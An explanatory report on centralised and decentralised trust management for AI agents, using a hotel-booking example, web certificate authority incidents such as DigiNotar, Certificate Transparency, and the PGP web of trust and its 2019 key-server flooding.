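# Centralised and decentralised trust management for autonomous agents: risks and trade-offs

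## Trust, reputation and who computes them

Trust management is the set of rules and mechanisms a party uses to decide whom to deal with and what to allow them to do. People rely largely on cues such as a shopfront or a friend's word. Software agents, programs that pursue a task with some independence, lack those cues, and they increasingly buy, sell and delegate work across company boundaries. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), one marketplace reports 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions worth about $50 million in total, and its participants have no shared trust layer. The average transaction is worth about thirty cents, far too little to pay for a human check of each counterparty.

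Suppose a firm of twelve people has an AI agent (one driven by a language model) that books its travel. The firm needs eight rooms for a trade fair, and two supplier agents respond. Alder asks for $1,900 and Birch for $2,200, both payable in advance, and the booking agent has dealt with neither. The firm is the agent's principal, the party it acts for, and also the relying party, the one that must decide whether to trust another. The firm could look both suppliers up with a global authority that certifies and scores everyone, or its agent could assess them from its own experience and its peers' reports.

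### Trust as a number

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of "trust" that are easily confused. Reliability trust is one party's estimate of the probability that another will do something on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on someone in a given situation, even though it may end badly. Jøsang gives the example of a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill will sensibly do so in a real fire, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability is the same.

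The booking works the same way. Suppose the firm puts the chance of failure at 5% for Alder and 1% for Birch. If missing the fair would cost $10,000, the expected cost, including the supplier's price, is $2,400 with Alder and $2,300 with Birch, so the firm should choose Birch despite its higher price. If missing the fair would cost only $5,000, the figures are $2,150 and $2,250, so the firm should choose Alder. Two firms that agree on all the facts about the suppliers can therefore be right to choose differently, because a failure would cost them different amounts.

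Reputation is a record or score of past behaviour drawn from several observers. It informs trust but does not determine it; as Jøsang points out, a person can sensibly say "I trust you despite your bad reputation". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes an AI agent's reputation, which is a public, verifiable history, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. Below, "local trust" means a value that one party computes for itself, and "global score" means a value that is the same for every relying party.

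Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis, gave trust a form that a program could compute. Values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh left out +1 because trust involves weighing evidence, and blind trust weighs none. Each agent has a basic trust (its general disposition), a general trust in each agent it knows, and a situational trust in that agent for a particular job. Marsh would let a brother drive to the airport, but not fly the plane. For agent *x* considering agent *y* in situation α, the formula is

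$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \hat{T}_x(y)$$

where *U* is the utility of the situation to *x*, *I* its importance, and the last term an estimate of general trust from comparable past dealings. Agent *x* cooperates if the result is above a threshold:

$$\frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \hat{T}_x(y)} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

In this example, the firm has now used Alder three times, with trust values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Utility is 0.8, importance 0.5, risk 0.3 and competence 0.6. An agent that Marsh would call a realist takes the mean of its experiences, 0.5. Its situational trust is 0.20, above the threshold of about 0.14, so it books. A pessimist takes the minimum, 0.2. Its situational trust is 0.08, below its threshold of about 0.19, so it refuses. Both agents have the same history, so their decisions differ entirely because of how they evaluate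 it.

The formula has flaws, some of which Marsh lists. Multiplying a negative utility by a negative trust gives a positive result, so an agent can "trust" a party it distrusts in a situation it wants to avoid. The formula's reliance on experience is the more serious limit here. With strangers, the agent has only its basic trust, which is the same for Alder as for Birch, so it needs evidence from somebody else to tell them apart.

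### Credentials and track records

Trust in a party rests on two main kinds of evidence. Credential-based trust relies on checking credentials, which are signed statements about such things as the party's name, owner or permissions. Behaviour-based trust relies on how the party has acted.

The term "trust management" was first applied to credentials. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) used it in *Decentralized Trust Management* for the problem of how to state security policies and credentials, and how to decide when to defer to a third party. They thought every secure application was solving this problem separately and badly. Certificates at the time tied a person's name to a public key, a number with which anyone can check that person's digital signatures. A certificate therefore showed who held the key, but not whether to trust the key for a particular purpose. To decide that, the application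 had to extract the name, look up what that name was allowed to do, and compare this with local policy. In a January 1996 mailing-list post, *"trust management" vs. "certified identity"*, Blaze (1996) described the alternative as abandoning certified identity and instead specifying what a key may do.

The PolicyMaker prototype attached permissions directly to keys, without using the keyholders' names. A policy could let one key sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, and of up to $5,000 with a second authorised key countersigning. The term "trust management" has since widened, as Jøsang notes, from access control to include collecting and processing ratings.

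A credential is quick to check and works on first meeting. A certificate could establish that a licensed travel company owns the agent Alder, but not that Alder's last ten customers got the rooms they had booked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that web certificates authenticate domain names rather than conduct, and that decentralised identifiers, a standard for self-managed digital identities, carry no record of behaviour. Credentials also depend on a trust anchor, a key or party that the relying party trusts without further proof, so the relying party must still decide whether to trust that anchor.

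Track records have the opposite profile. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of trust systems built on shared ledgers, find that credential-based systems cope poorly with changing conditions, while behaviour-based ones adapt but suffer from a "cold start": a newcomer has no history to judge. The arithmetic of scoring shows how this plays out. In the simplest version of a method that Jøsang describes, a supplier with *r* good and *s* bad ratings scores

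$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

If Alder has two good ratings out of two, it scores 0.75. If Birch has 90 out of 100, it scores 0.89 and ranks higher despite its ten failures, because there is much more evidence behind its score. A supplier with no ratings gets 0.5, so a supplier whose score has fallen below 0.5 gains by dropping its identity and returning under a new one, which is called whitewashing. A system can discourage this by giving newcomers a lower starting score, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

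An agent can base its ratings of others on its own dealings with them, on testimony from other agents, or on both. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) reports that most models take a weighted average of the two, and many weight them equally. It also reports one experiment in which testimony gave an accurate picture sooner but direct experience was more useful in the long run, though the experiment did not account for biased testimony. An agent must also decide how far to trust its witnesses, who may be lying or incompetent. A peer that always pays its bills may be a poor judge of hotels, so Jøsang separates trust in someone's service from trust in their recommendations.

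### Six functions, each central or not

Trust management consists of several functions that different parties can perform, so the common labels "centralised" and "decentralised" are too coarse for a whole system. Jøsang distinguished between where a system collects ratings and who computes the score. At least six functions can be central, local or federated. Federated means that several independent authorities accept one another's statements under agreed rules.

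| Function | Central | Federated | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | One registry assigns all names | Registries recognise one another's names | Each agent makes its own key and uses it as a name |
| Certifying identity | One authority signs for everyone | Each authority signs for its own members | Acquaintances vouch, or the relying party checks |
| Storing evidence | One operator's database | Members open their records to one another | Each party keeps its own log |
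| Computing scores | One global score per agent | Members score by an agreed method | Each party computes its own value |
| Deciding admission | One operator lets agents in | One member's approval counts with the rest | Each party decides for itself |
| Revoking | One withdrawal binds everyone | The issuer withdraws and notifies the others | Each party strikes the agent off its own list |

Revocation here means withdrawing a credential before it expires and getting relying parties to notice, and the second half is usually the hard one.

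The booking could be arranged in many of the ways shown in this table. At one end, a single travel marketplace performs all six functions. Alder and Birch register there, the operator checks their documents and publishes a score for each, and the booking agent reads the two scores. This takes little work for the firm, but if the operator misjudges Alder, every buyer on the marketplace gets the same wrong score.

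An intermediate design federates naming, certification and storage but keeps scoring local. Suppose the hotel trade associations of two countries accept each other's certificates. Birch's association vouches for Birch, and the firm's agent relies on that although it has no dealings with the association. Members share complaint records, but there is no official score, so the agent weighs the complaints in its own way. It might ignore late check-in and count cancellations double.

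At the fully decentralised end, both suppliers present keys they generated themselves. The agent asks peers it has dealt with before whether they know either supplier, weights each answer by how much it trusts that peer, and limits its exposure by paying for a single room first. Nobody can exclude Alder from the network, but there is also no way to ensure that the next buyer hears about it if Alder takes the money and vanishes.

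*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Trust comes from provenance where one organisation runs every agent, is mediated under a shared framework, and is "verified or absent" in an open environment. The open network belongs in the last tier. The marketplace and the trade associations both fall under shared frameworks, since that tier covers rules set by a mediating party as well as rules agreed among equals. These two designs therefore share a tier even though they differ on most rows of the table.

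A network whose design is local in all six rows can still drift toward a centre in use. Jiang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in systems that use reputation, in which a high score makes others trust an agent more, which raises its score further, until a few dominant parties hold the influence that the design was meant to spread.

### The two arguments

The argument for a global authority, a body whose statements about others all relying parties accept, has four premises.

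- **Strangers need a common reference.** Local experience gave the booking agent the same number for Alder and Birch. Somebody whom both sides recognise has to supply the difference.
- **False identities must be costly.** If names are free, Alder can create fifty customers and have them all praise it (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues would tie each agent to a verified principal, so that endorsements tracing back to one principal no longer look like a crowd.
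- **One revocation should reach everyone.** Tomašev and colleagues want a sudden fall in an agent's reputation to cancel its active permissions along the whole chain of agents to which work has passed. Fifty separate blocklists do this slowly or not at all.
- **Someone must answer for errors.** Reid and colleagues hold that a responsible party should be identifiable and answerable for each agent. Where no one issues identities, an agent can cheat and simply present itself as a different agent next time.

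The argument for local computation has four of its own.

- **Trust depends on the task and the evaluator.** *AgentReputation* (2026) faults existing blockchain platforms for boiling reputation down to a single quantity without context. Jøsang's own example is telling: on a five-level scale, ten middling ratings and an even split between the worst and best ratings both average out at 0.5. A firm that cannot afford to miss its fair should not treat those two suppliers alike.
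- **An authority's error or capture harms everyone.** *Trust Without Trusting* observes that whoever draws a boundary gains authority over it and can use that authority opaquely. Marsh, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, adds that people stop trusting an enforcement agency that nobody can punish.
- **A centre lags behind a changing population.** Agents appear, change and vanish faster than an office can review them. Blaze and colleagues thought that top-down hierarchies would not scale past a single community of interest, and Reid and colleagues doubt that one issuer could cover a population spread over many jurisdictions.
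- **Entry should not need permission.** Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, build an identity system for AI agents in which the human operator controls the identity and no registration authority exists. A new supplier can start trading today.

Some of these premises are compatible because they concern different functions. A firm can take names and revocations from a central body and still do its own scoring. Blaze and colleagues rejected both pure forms for commerce. They found an informal web of introductions too unreliable, and they argued that a single worldwide tree of authorities would force competitors into trust relationships they had no reason to accept. They preferred to let each party choose its authorities according to the stakes, so a firm might accept two ordinary certifiers for small purchases but insist on a more reliable certifier for large ones.

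Making identities hard to obtain conflicts directly with keeping entry open, because any fee or identity check that deters someone from creating fifty fake customers also burdens honest newcomers. The question is how much openness to give up for how much protection. Speed is also disputed. A central revocation reaches everyone at once only if relying parties check for it, and a local log is up to date only about agents its owner has met. Both issues are more about measurement than principle.

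To address capture, *Trust Without Trusting* proposes to leave authority where it is but make each use of it recomputable, so that an outsider can rerun a decision and check whether it followed the rules. If the marketplace wrongly removed Alder, anyone could prove it, but Alder would stay off until the operator chose to reinstate it.

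## The web's certificate authorities

When a browser opens a secure web page, it relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a website's name and signs a certificate confirming it. The booking agent relies on the same system when it connects to Birch's site, and some registries base AI agents' names on it. Web certification is centralised in that almost everyone relies on the same short list of authorities, but no single body runs it. Many authorities issue certificates, and a handful of browser makers decide whose certificates to accept.

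### How a browser checks a site

Suppose Birch trades at birch.example. Its server sends a certificate that ties this name to a public key at the start of each connection. The browser then runs five checks.

1. It verifies the signature of the authority that issued the certificate. This is normally an intermediate authority, whose own certificate the server sends along, so the browser verifies the signature on that one too.
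2. It follows the signatures upward until it reaches a root certificate in its root store, the list of trust anchors that comes with the browser or the operating system. Nobody vouches for a root. It counts because it is on the list.
3. It compares names. The certificate must list birch.example itself or, for an address such as rooms.birch.example, a wildcard such as `*.birch.example`.
4. It checks that today falls between the certificate's start and expiry dates.
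5. It makes the server sign part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, because anyone can copy a certificate but only the keyholder can sign.

Authorities use intermediates so they can keep the root key offline. If an intruder steals an intermediate's key, the authority can replace the intermediate without browsers having to change their root stores.

### Any authority can certify any name

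None of the five checks establishes whether Birch chose the authority that signed the certificate. If Birch buys its certificates from DigiCert, a large American authority, a certificate for birch.example from any other authority in the root store also passes. Birch can publish a list of the authorities it permits, but only authorities consult that list, so an intruder who controls an authority can ignore it. Birch's safety therefore depends on the least secure authority in the store.

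Suppose there are 100 authorities and each has an independent 0.1% chance of compromise per year. The chance that at least one falls is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

per year, and about 63% over ten years. With a single authority of the same quality it would be 0.1% per year. That authority's failure would expose every site at once, however, and browsers could hardly expel it.

The 0.1% is an illustration, and the result also depends on assuming that failures are independent. No matter how the failures are related, the chance of at least one per year cannot exceed 100 × 0.1%, or 10%, so independence already gives nearly the worst figure. If all 100 authorities had the same flaw and always failed together, the chance would be only 0.1% per year, but Birch could not then get a replacement certificate from another authority. Real authorities' failures are partly correlated. *CAs are issuing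 broken certificates again* reports that 16 authorities mishandled the same technical transitions within one week. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) links a mass revocation to an incident with EJBCA, a software package that other authorities also run.

The calculation also treats all authorities as equally secure. Suppose instead that 99 of them have a 0.05% chance of compromise and one has a 5.05% chance, which leaves the average at 0.1%. The chance of at least one compromise barely changes, at 9.6%, but expelling the weak authority cuts it to 4.8%. The system therefore benefits from having somebody who can find and remove bad authorities.

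It takes work to know which certificate authorities a browser trusts. The Japanese authority SECOM (2026) describes one case in an incident report. Google's Chrome team complained that a certificate SECOM had issued to link two of its own roots had extended Chrome's trust to outside authorities the team had not approved.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed how an intruder took over DigiNotar. The intruder entered through its public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved into the office network, and by 1 July had tunnelled into the protected segment that held the certificate servers. The intruder compromised all eight of those servers.

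To sign anything, the intruder also needed private keys that DigiNotar kept in a separate hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. Some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, so at least some keys must have been active. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, which covers Fox-IT's interim report, mentions easily cracked passwords, unpatched software and missing antivirus protection.

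Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates covering 53 names. Fox-IT could not confirm that the list was complete, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, when it restored a broken automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security firm, and by the end of July thought it had contained the incident, but it had missed a certificate for `*.google.com`.

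From 4 August an attacker used that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, most likely by planting false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses. This could expose their email and passwords. DigiNotar's status server, which browsers query to check whether a certificate is still valid, received requests about the certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% were in Iran, and a sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and anonymity services. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never send such queries.

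The false certificate passed all the standard checks. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was blocking the site. Google had built an extra check for its own sites into Chrome, using a technique called pinning, in which the browser stores the keys or authorities it accepts for a domain name. The check that caught the attack therefore ran in the relying party's own software. Because it covered only Google's domain names, it would not have detected a false certificate for Birch's.

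DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that still trusted it did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers, who included lawyers, notaries and ministries, had to replace their certificates because nobody could reliably tell genuine ones from forgeries.

### Certificate Transparency

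Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) credits the DigiNotar break-in with prompting Certificate Transparency, a system of transparency logs. These are public, append-only records that let outsiders check what authorities have issued. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry. The authority includes the timestamps in the final certificate, and many browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Site owners or their monitoring services then search the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

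A log must also make it hard for its operator to delete an entry without being noticed, and it does so using hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The log hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains. Any change to an old entry changes the final value, which outsiders can compare with the one they recorded earlier. Proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

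Logging detects false certificates but does not prevent them. An intruder with the same access to an authority today could still issue a certificate for Google, log it, and use it until somebody noticed and acted.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a case that shows how long that can take. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up site names. Cloudflare had not authorised any of them. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. It revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months.

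Cloudflare missed the certificates even though they were in the logs and it operates both a log and an alert service for its customers. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filtering could not cope with the volume, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domain names. In September 2025 its staff misjudged two private reports before acting on a third, sent to a public mailing list. Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but said the detection was lucky. Most software that looks up site names does not require log timestamps, so it would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

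Authorities can also be tricked into issuing certificates without a break-in. In January 2026, *Regarding the LiteSSL Certificate Issuance Authentication Vulnerability* (Lambdin, 2026) relayed a researcher's finding about LiteSSL, a free certificate service from the Chinese authority TrustAsia. An applicant who had passed the check for their own domain could then get a wildcard certificate for someone else's. Public records made this easier by supplying a list of domains to try. TrustAsia suspended the service the same day. According to SecurityWeek's *SSL.com Scrambles to Patch Certificate Issuance Vulnerability*, a researcher exploited a different flaw at SSL.com to get a certificate for Alibaba Cloud's website.

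These three cases came to light within about a year. If there are 100 authorities, that is roughly 3% per authority per year, which gives about a 95% chance of at least one such fault in a year. This estimate is crude and counts faults that outsiders reported rather than attacks. Even so, 0.1% seems far too low as an estimate of how often an authority will certify the wrong party for any reason.

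### Who governs the authorities

Browser makers decide which authorities are in their root stores, and an authority outside the major stores has little of value to sell. Google's test for Chrome is whether an authority's value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations. Rejecting all its certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Google chose to do it in stages. In April 2018 Chrome would stop accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject all certificates from Symantec's old infrastructure.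 Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

Entrust lost its trusted status in Chrome without any break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, while older ones would work until they expired. Chrome took the date of issue from the log timestamps, so Entrust could not backdate certificates to avoid the cutoff. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's Wilkinson (2024) called the decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* reports that Chrome has since set a similar cutoff for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary, covering certificates issued after July 2025.

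This power has limits. A company could keep trusting Entrust on its own computers by installing the root certificate itself, so Google had changed the default but had not banned Entrust. Chrome on iPhones was also unaffected, because Apple does not let Chrome use its own root store there. Root stores also differ in which authorities they include. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla had never included Fina by default, so its false certificates for 1.1.1.1 could deceive only software that used another list, such as Microsoft's.

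One browser maker can change the rules for everyone. *Web PKI ditches TLS client authentication*, by Ristić, describes how Chrome's policy of February 2025 required roots in its store to be used only for authenticating websites. Organisations that had used certificates from the same roots to identify the connecting party, or to sign email or software, had to find another source. Google and Microsoft also run certificate authorities, so they set rules for their competitors. Authorities can vote on common standards in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body they share with browser makers, but no vote there obliges a browser to keep an authority in its store.

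### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

When a thief steals Birch's private key, Birch asks its authority to revoke the certificate, and browsers then have to learn that it has been revoked. They can download lists of revoked certificates, which grow long and go out of date, or ask the authority's status server about each certificate. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) concludes that neither method protects users adequately at the scale of the internet. A page may draw on dozens of sites, each needing its own query, and the queries slow the page down and reveal to the authority what a person is visiting. Browsers have usually accepted the certificate when they got no answer, so an attacker who controls the connection can get around the check by blocking the query.

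A certificate status server can also give a wrong answer. DigiNotar's server initially replied that certificates with unknown serial numbers were valid, because it checked only for certificates that DigiNotar had revoked. On 1 September 2011 DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. The server then stopped approving the remaining false certificates, including any that nobody had found.

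Certificate authorities may be slow to revoke certificates. The rules give them 24 hours in serious cases and five days in many others. Microsoft's certificate authority, Microsoft PKI Services, missed a five-day deadline in 2025. Meeting the deadline can also disrupt customers. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told users of an academic certificate service that the Greek authority HARICA had violated its own certificate policy. Every server certificate the service had issued between 27 March and 20 July would become invalid on 25 July.

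Expiry avoids most of these problems because the browser needs only a clock to check it. Apple therefore proposed the ballot to cut the maximum lifetime in stages. It passed with 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. DigiCert publishes the dates of the first stages, and the ballot gives the last. The right-hand column covers the case where a thief steals a key at a random point in the certificate's life and no browser learns of the revocation.

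| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time the thief can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

In December 2026, a certificate can therefore last at most 200 days. Authorities must also check more often who controls a domain. They may now reuse a check for up to 200 days, but by 2029 for only ten. Without repeated checks, an authority could keep renewing a certificate for someone who had sold the domain.

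Short lifetimes do much less against a compromised authority. If the intruder issued the Google certificate on 10 July 2011, it would have expired on 26 August under a 47-day limit, after three weeks of mass interception and only two days before the user's post. An intruder who still had access could also have issued another. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, argued that the final cut, from 100 to 47 days, is too drastic and that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether, as Helme reports in *Shorter certificates are coming*.

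Shorter certificate lifetimes also make Birch more dependent on its authority. With 47-day certificates, Birch must renew about eight times a year instead of once. If the authority refuses to renew or has a long outage, Birch's site can go offline within weeks. An advantage of having many authorities is that Birch can switch to another one.

### Replacing weak cryptography

All of this relies on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They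 now plan to move to the post-quantum standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the affected algorithms, so Birch cannot tell from the announcement whether its own certificate is at risk.

The US government had already urged organisations to switch faster. On 2 December eight companies backed that call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which control three of the main root stores. The government's guidance is not binding, but browser makers can enforce a switch on the web by setting a date after which authorities must use new algorithms, and a later date after which browsers reject the old ones.

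As long as browsers accept a broken algorithm, an attacker can use it to forge new certificates, however few genuine ones remain. Short certificate lifetimes let browser makers reject the algorithm sooner. If authorities stopped using an old algorithm at the end of 2026, the last 200-day certificate would expire in mid-July 2027, and browsers could then reject the algorithm without breaking sites that had renewed on time. Under the old 398-day limit, they would have had to wait until early 2028.

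A browser maker can also choose the form of the replacement. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and each connection carries several. The Hacker News' *Certificate Authority* reports that Google has no immediate plan to admit conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures to Chrome's root store. Google is instead developing Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs the top of a hash tree that covers many certificates, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Every authority that wants to reach Chrome's users will have to follow Google's choice, even if it is a bad one.

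In a system without a centre, nobody can set either date. Where users certify one another, each must make a new key, collect new signatures and persuade contacts to update their software. A cautious user can start today without asking anyone, but must keep accepting old signatures or lose touch with peers who have not switched. The danger therefore lasts until the slowest peers switch.

The problem is worse where an agent's key is also its name, as in the fully decentralised version of the booking. A new key makes Birch a new agent, with no track record. Birch can use its old key to sign a statement that the new key belongs to it, but peers can rely on that statement only if they receive it before somebody learns to forge the old key's signatures. After that, Alder could forge a similar statement for its own key and claim Birch's history. A web authority would only need to check again who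 controls birch.example and certify the new key.

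## The PGP web of trust

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, lets people encrypt messages and sign files without relying on a certificate authority. Users sign one another's keys after confirming them, and these signatures form the web of trust. Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), a draft specification, contrasts it with web certificates, which largely assume a handful of roots that everyone trusts. A PGP user starts from their own key and chooses whose signatures to rely on, so two users can reach different conclusions from the same signatures.

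### GnuPG's validity rule

GnuPG is a free program that follows the OpenPGP standard, as PGP does. It keeps two values for each key, validity and owner trust. Validity is whether the key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is the user's rating of how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them. The user sets owner trust by hand as unknown, none, marginal or full, and GnuPG calculates validity from these ratings.

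GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* gives the classic rule that a key is valid if it has been signed by the user, one fully trusted person, or three marginally trusted people. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain of signatures back to the user's key can have at most five steps.

Suppose Ines, who works at the firm with the booking agent, has met Ben, Carla and Dev and signed their keys. All three have signed Emil's key, and Emil has signed Farah's. Ines has met neither Emil nor Farah. The validity GnuPG assigns to their keys depends on her owner-trust settings.

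| Ines's settings | Emil's key | Farah's key |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, Carla and Dev marginal; Emil unknown | Valid | Not valid |
| Ben, Carla and Dev marginal; Emil full | Valid | Valid |
| Ben and Carla marginal; Dev none; Emil full | Only marginally valid | Not valid |
| Ben full; everyone else unknown | Valid | Not valid |

In the third row, Ines has learned that Dev signs carelessly, so Emil's key has only two signatures that count and is no longer fully valid. Farah's key is no longer fully valid either, even though Ines still fully trusts Emil, because GnuPG ignores signatures from a key that is not fully valid.

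### Why judgement does not pass along a chain

In the first row, Ines can be confident that Emil's key is his, but she has no reason to rely on what he signs. Ben's signature on Emil's key certifies only that the key belongs to him. Even if Ben thinks Emil would sign anything, Ines cannot tell, because GnuPG treats owner trust as private and omits it from exported keys.

Even if Ben published his opinion of Emil, Ines would need to know whether Ben is a good judge of other people's diligence, which is a different skill from checking a passport. A longer chain would require Ben to be a good judge of people who judge others, and so on. Finney, in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, therefore rejects the popular idea that any path of signatures between two people is enough. The user must know at least one of the people who signed the key, personally or by reputation. O'Reilly admits in *Trust,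 Validity, and Authority* that even people who know the system best sometimes confuse the two values.

Suppose an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling any one signer. A five-step chain relies on four people besides Ines, so the chance of fooling at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If Ines instead requires three signatures on the same key, the impostor must fool all three signers, and the chance falls to 0.1%. This assumes that the three are independent. But one person can hold many keys, as the OpenPGP developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor pointed out in a reply to *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013). If the same person holds all three signing keys, the chance is back to 10%.

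Setting owner trust by hand protects Ines against a Sybil attack. An attacker can create a thousand identities that all sign one another's keys, but their signatures don't count unless Ines gives those identities owner trust. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) considers such an attack unlikely for this reason. The drawback is that Ines can use only signatures from people she has assessed herself.

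### The size and shape of the network

Ulrich and colleagues analysed a December 2009 snapshot of the public key servers, the directories where users publish their keys.

| Group of keys | Number | Share of all keys |
|---|---|---|
| All keys on the servers | 2,725,504 | 100% |
| Usable keys with a valid signature to or from another key | 325,410 | 12% |
| Largest group in which every key has a path to every other | 44,952 | 1.6% |

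Only users in the last group could get the full benefit of the network, and even they faced the five-step limit. Within five steps, the best-placed key could reach about 40,100 others, while three-quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500. These figures are upper bounds because they count every signer as trusted. Most keys in the group also had only one or two signatures from others, so they could not meet the three-signer test and needed a signer whom the user fully trusted.

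The network depended less on its best-connected members than the researchers had expected. Removing the 240 keys with the most connections still left a group of about 40,000, and halving the group required removing about 5,000. Three of the hubs were certificate authorities, including one run by the German publisher Heise. Removing all three left 42,455 keys connected, although Ulrich and colleagues advise newcomers to get a signature from one. However, the size of the group is a generous measure of robustness because it includes keys connected by paths of any length.

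### The 2019 flooding of the key servers

Early PGP developers feared that governments would force key-server operators to replace people's keys. Hansen recalls in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that they therefore decided servers should never delete anything. Servers around the world compared their records, and if one lost an entry, the others restored it. Anyone could also attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the signature was permanent.

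In late June 2019, unknown attackers used this to add huge numbers of bogus signatures to the keys of Hansen and Gillmor. Hansen's key ended up with almost 150,000. The attack made the genuine keys nearly unusable, though it did not make any false key valid. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor reports that his own key had grown to 17 megabytes, and that checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen warned that an attacker could do the same to a software vendor's key and so stop Linux systems from installing updates.

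Developers had known about the weakness for over a decade. Neal (2019), writing for the rival program Sequoia PGP, thought nobody could prevent such attacks without redesigning the servers. According to Hansen, no maintainer felt able to overhaul the server software, and every operator would have had to install any fix. The lack of a central authority, which was meant to protect the network from governments, made the network very hard to fix.

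GnuPG's developers changed their own program instead. Koch (2019) announced in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* on 9 July that the program would by default ignore all signatures from other people on keys fetched from these servers. In his note on the code change, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk* (2019), he conceded that this made the servers unusable for the web of trust. The next day Schwartz (2019) reported in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman* that the change had broken Arch Linux's package manager. Hansen and Gillmor both recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which left out other people's signatures. Users could still exchange signatures directly, but by default they no longer got them from a public directory.

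### The cost to ordinary users

The web of trust had failed to attract most people long before the flooding. *Building your web of trust*, part of the GnuPG handbook, calls building one "a daunting task" and describes the obstacles as social rather than technical. A user's correspondents must also use GnuPG, and enough of them must sign keys.

Before Ines can write securely to Farah, she has to create a key and keep it safe. She also has to meet Ben, Carla and Dev, compare fingerprints (short codes that identify their keys), and decide how careful each of them is. She then has to decide the same about Emil, whom she has never met. When she visits a hotel's website, her browser does the equivalent work automatically. The effort might be reasonable for a few colleagues, but Ines and a hotel abroad may have no acquaintances in common.

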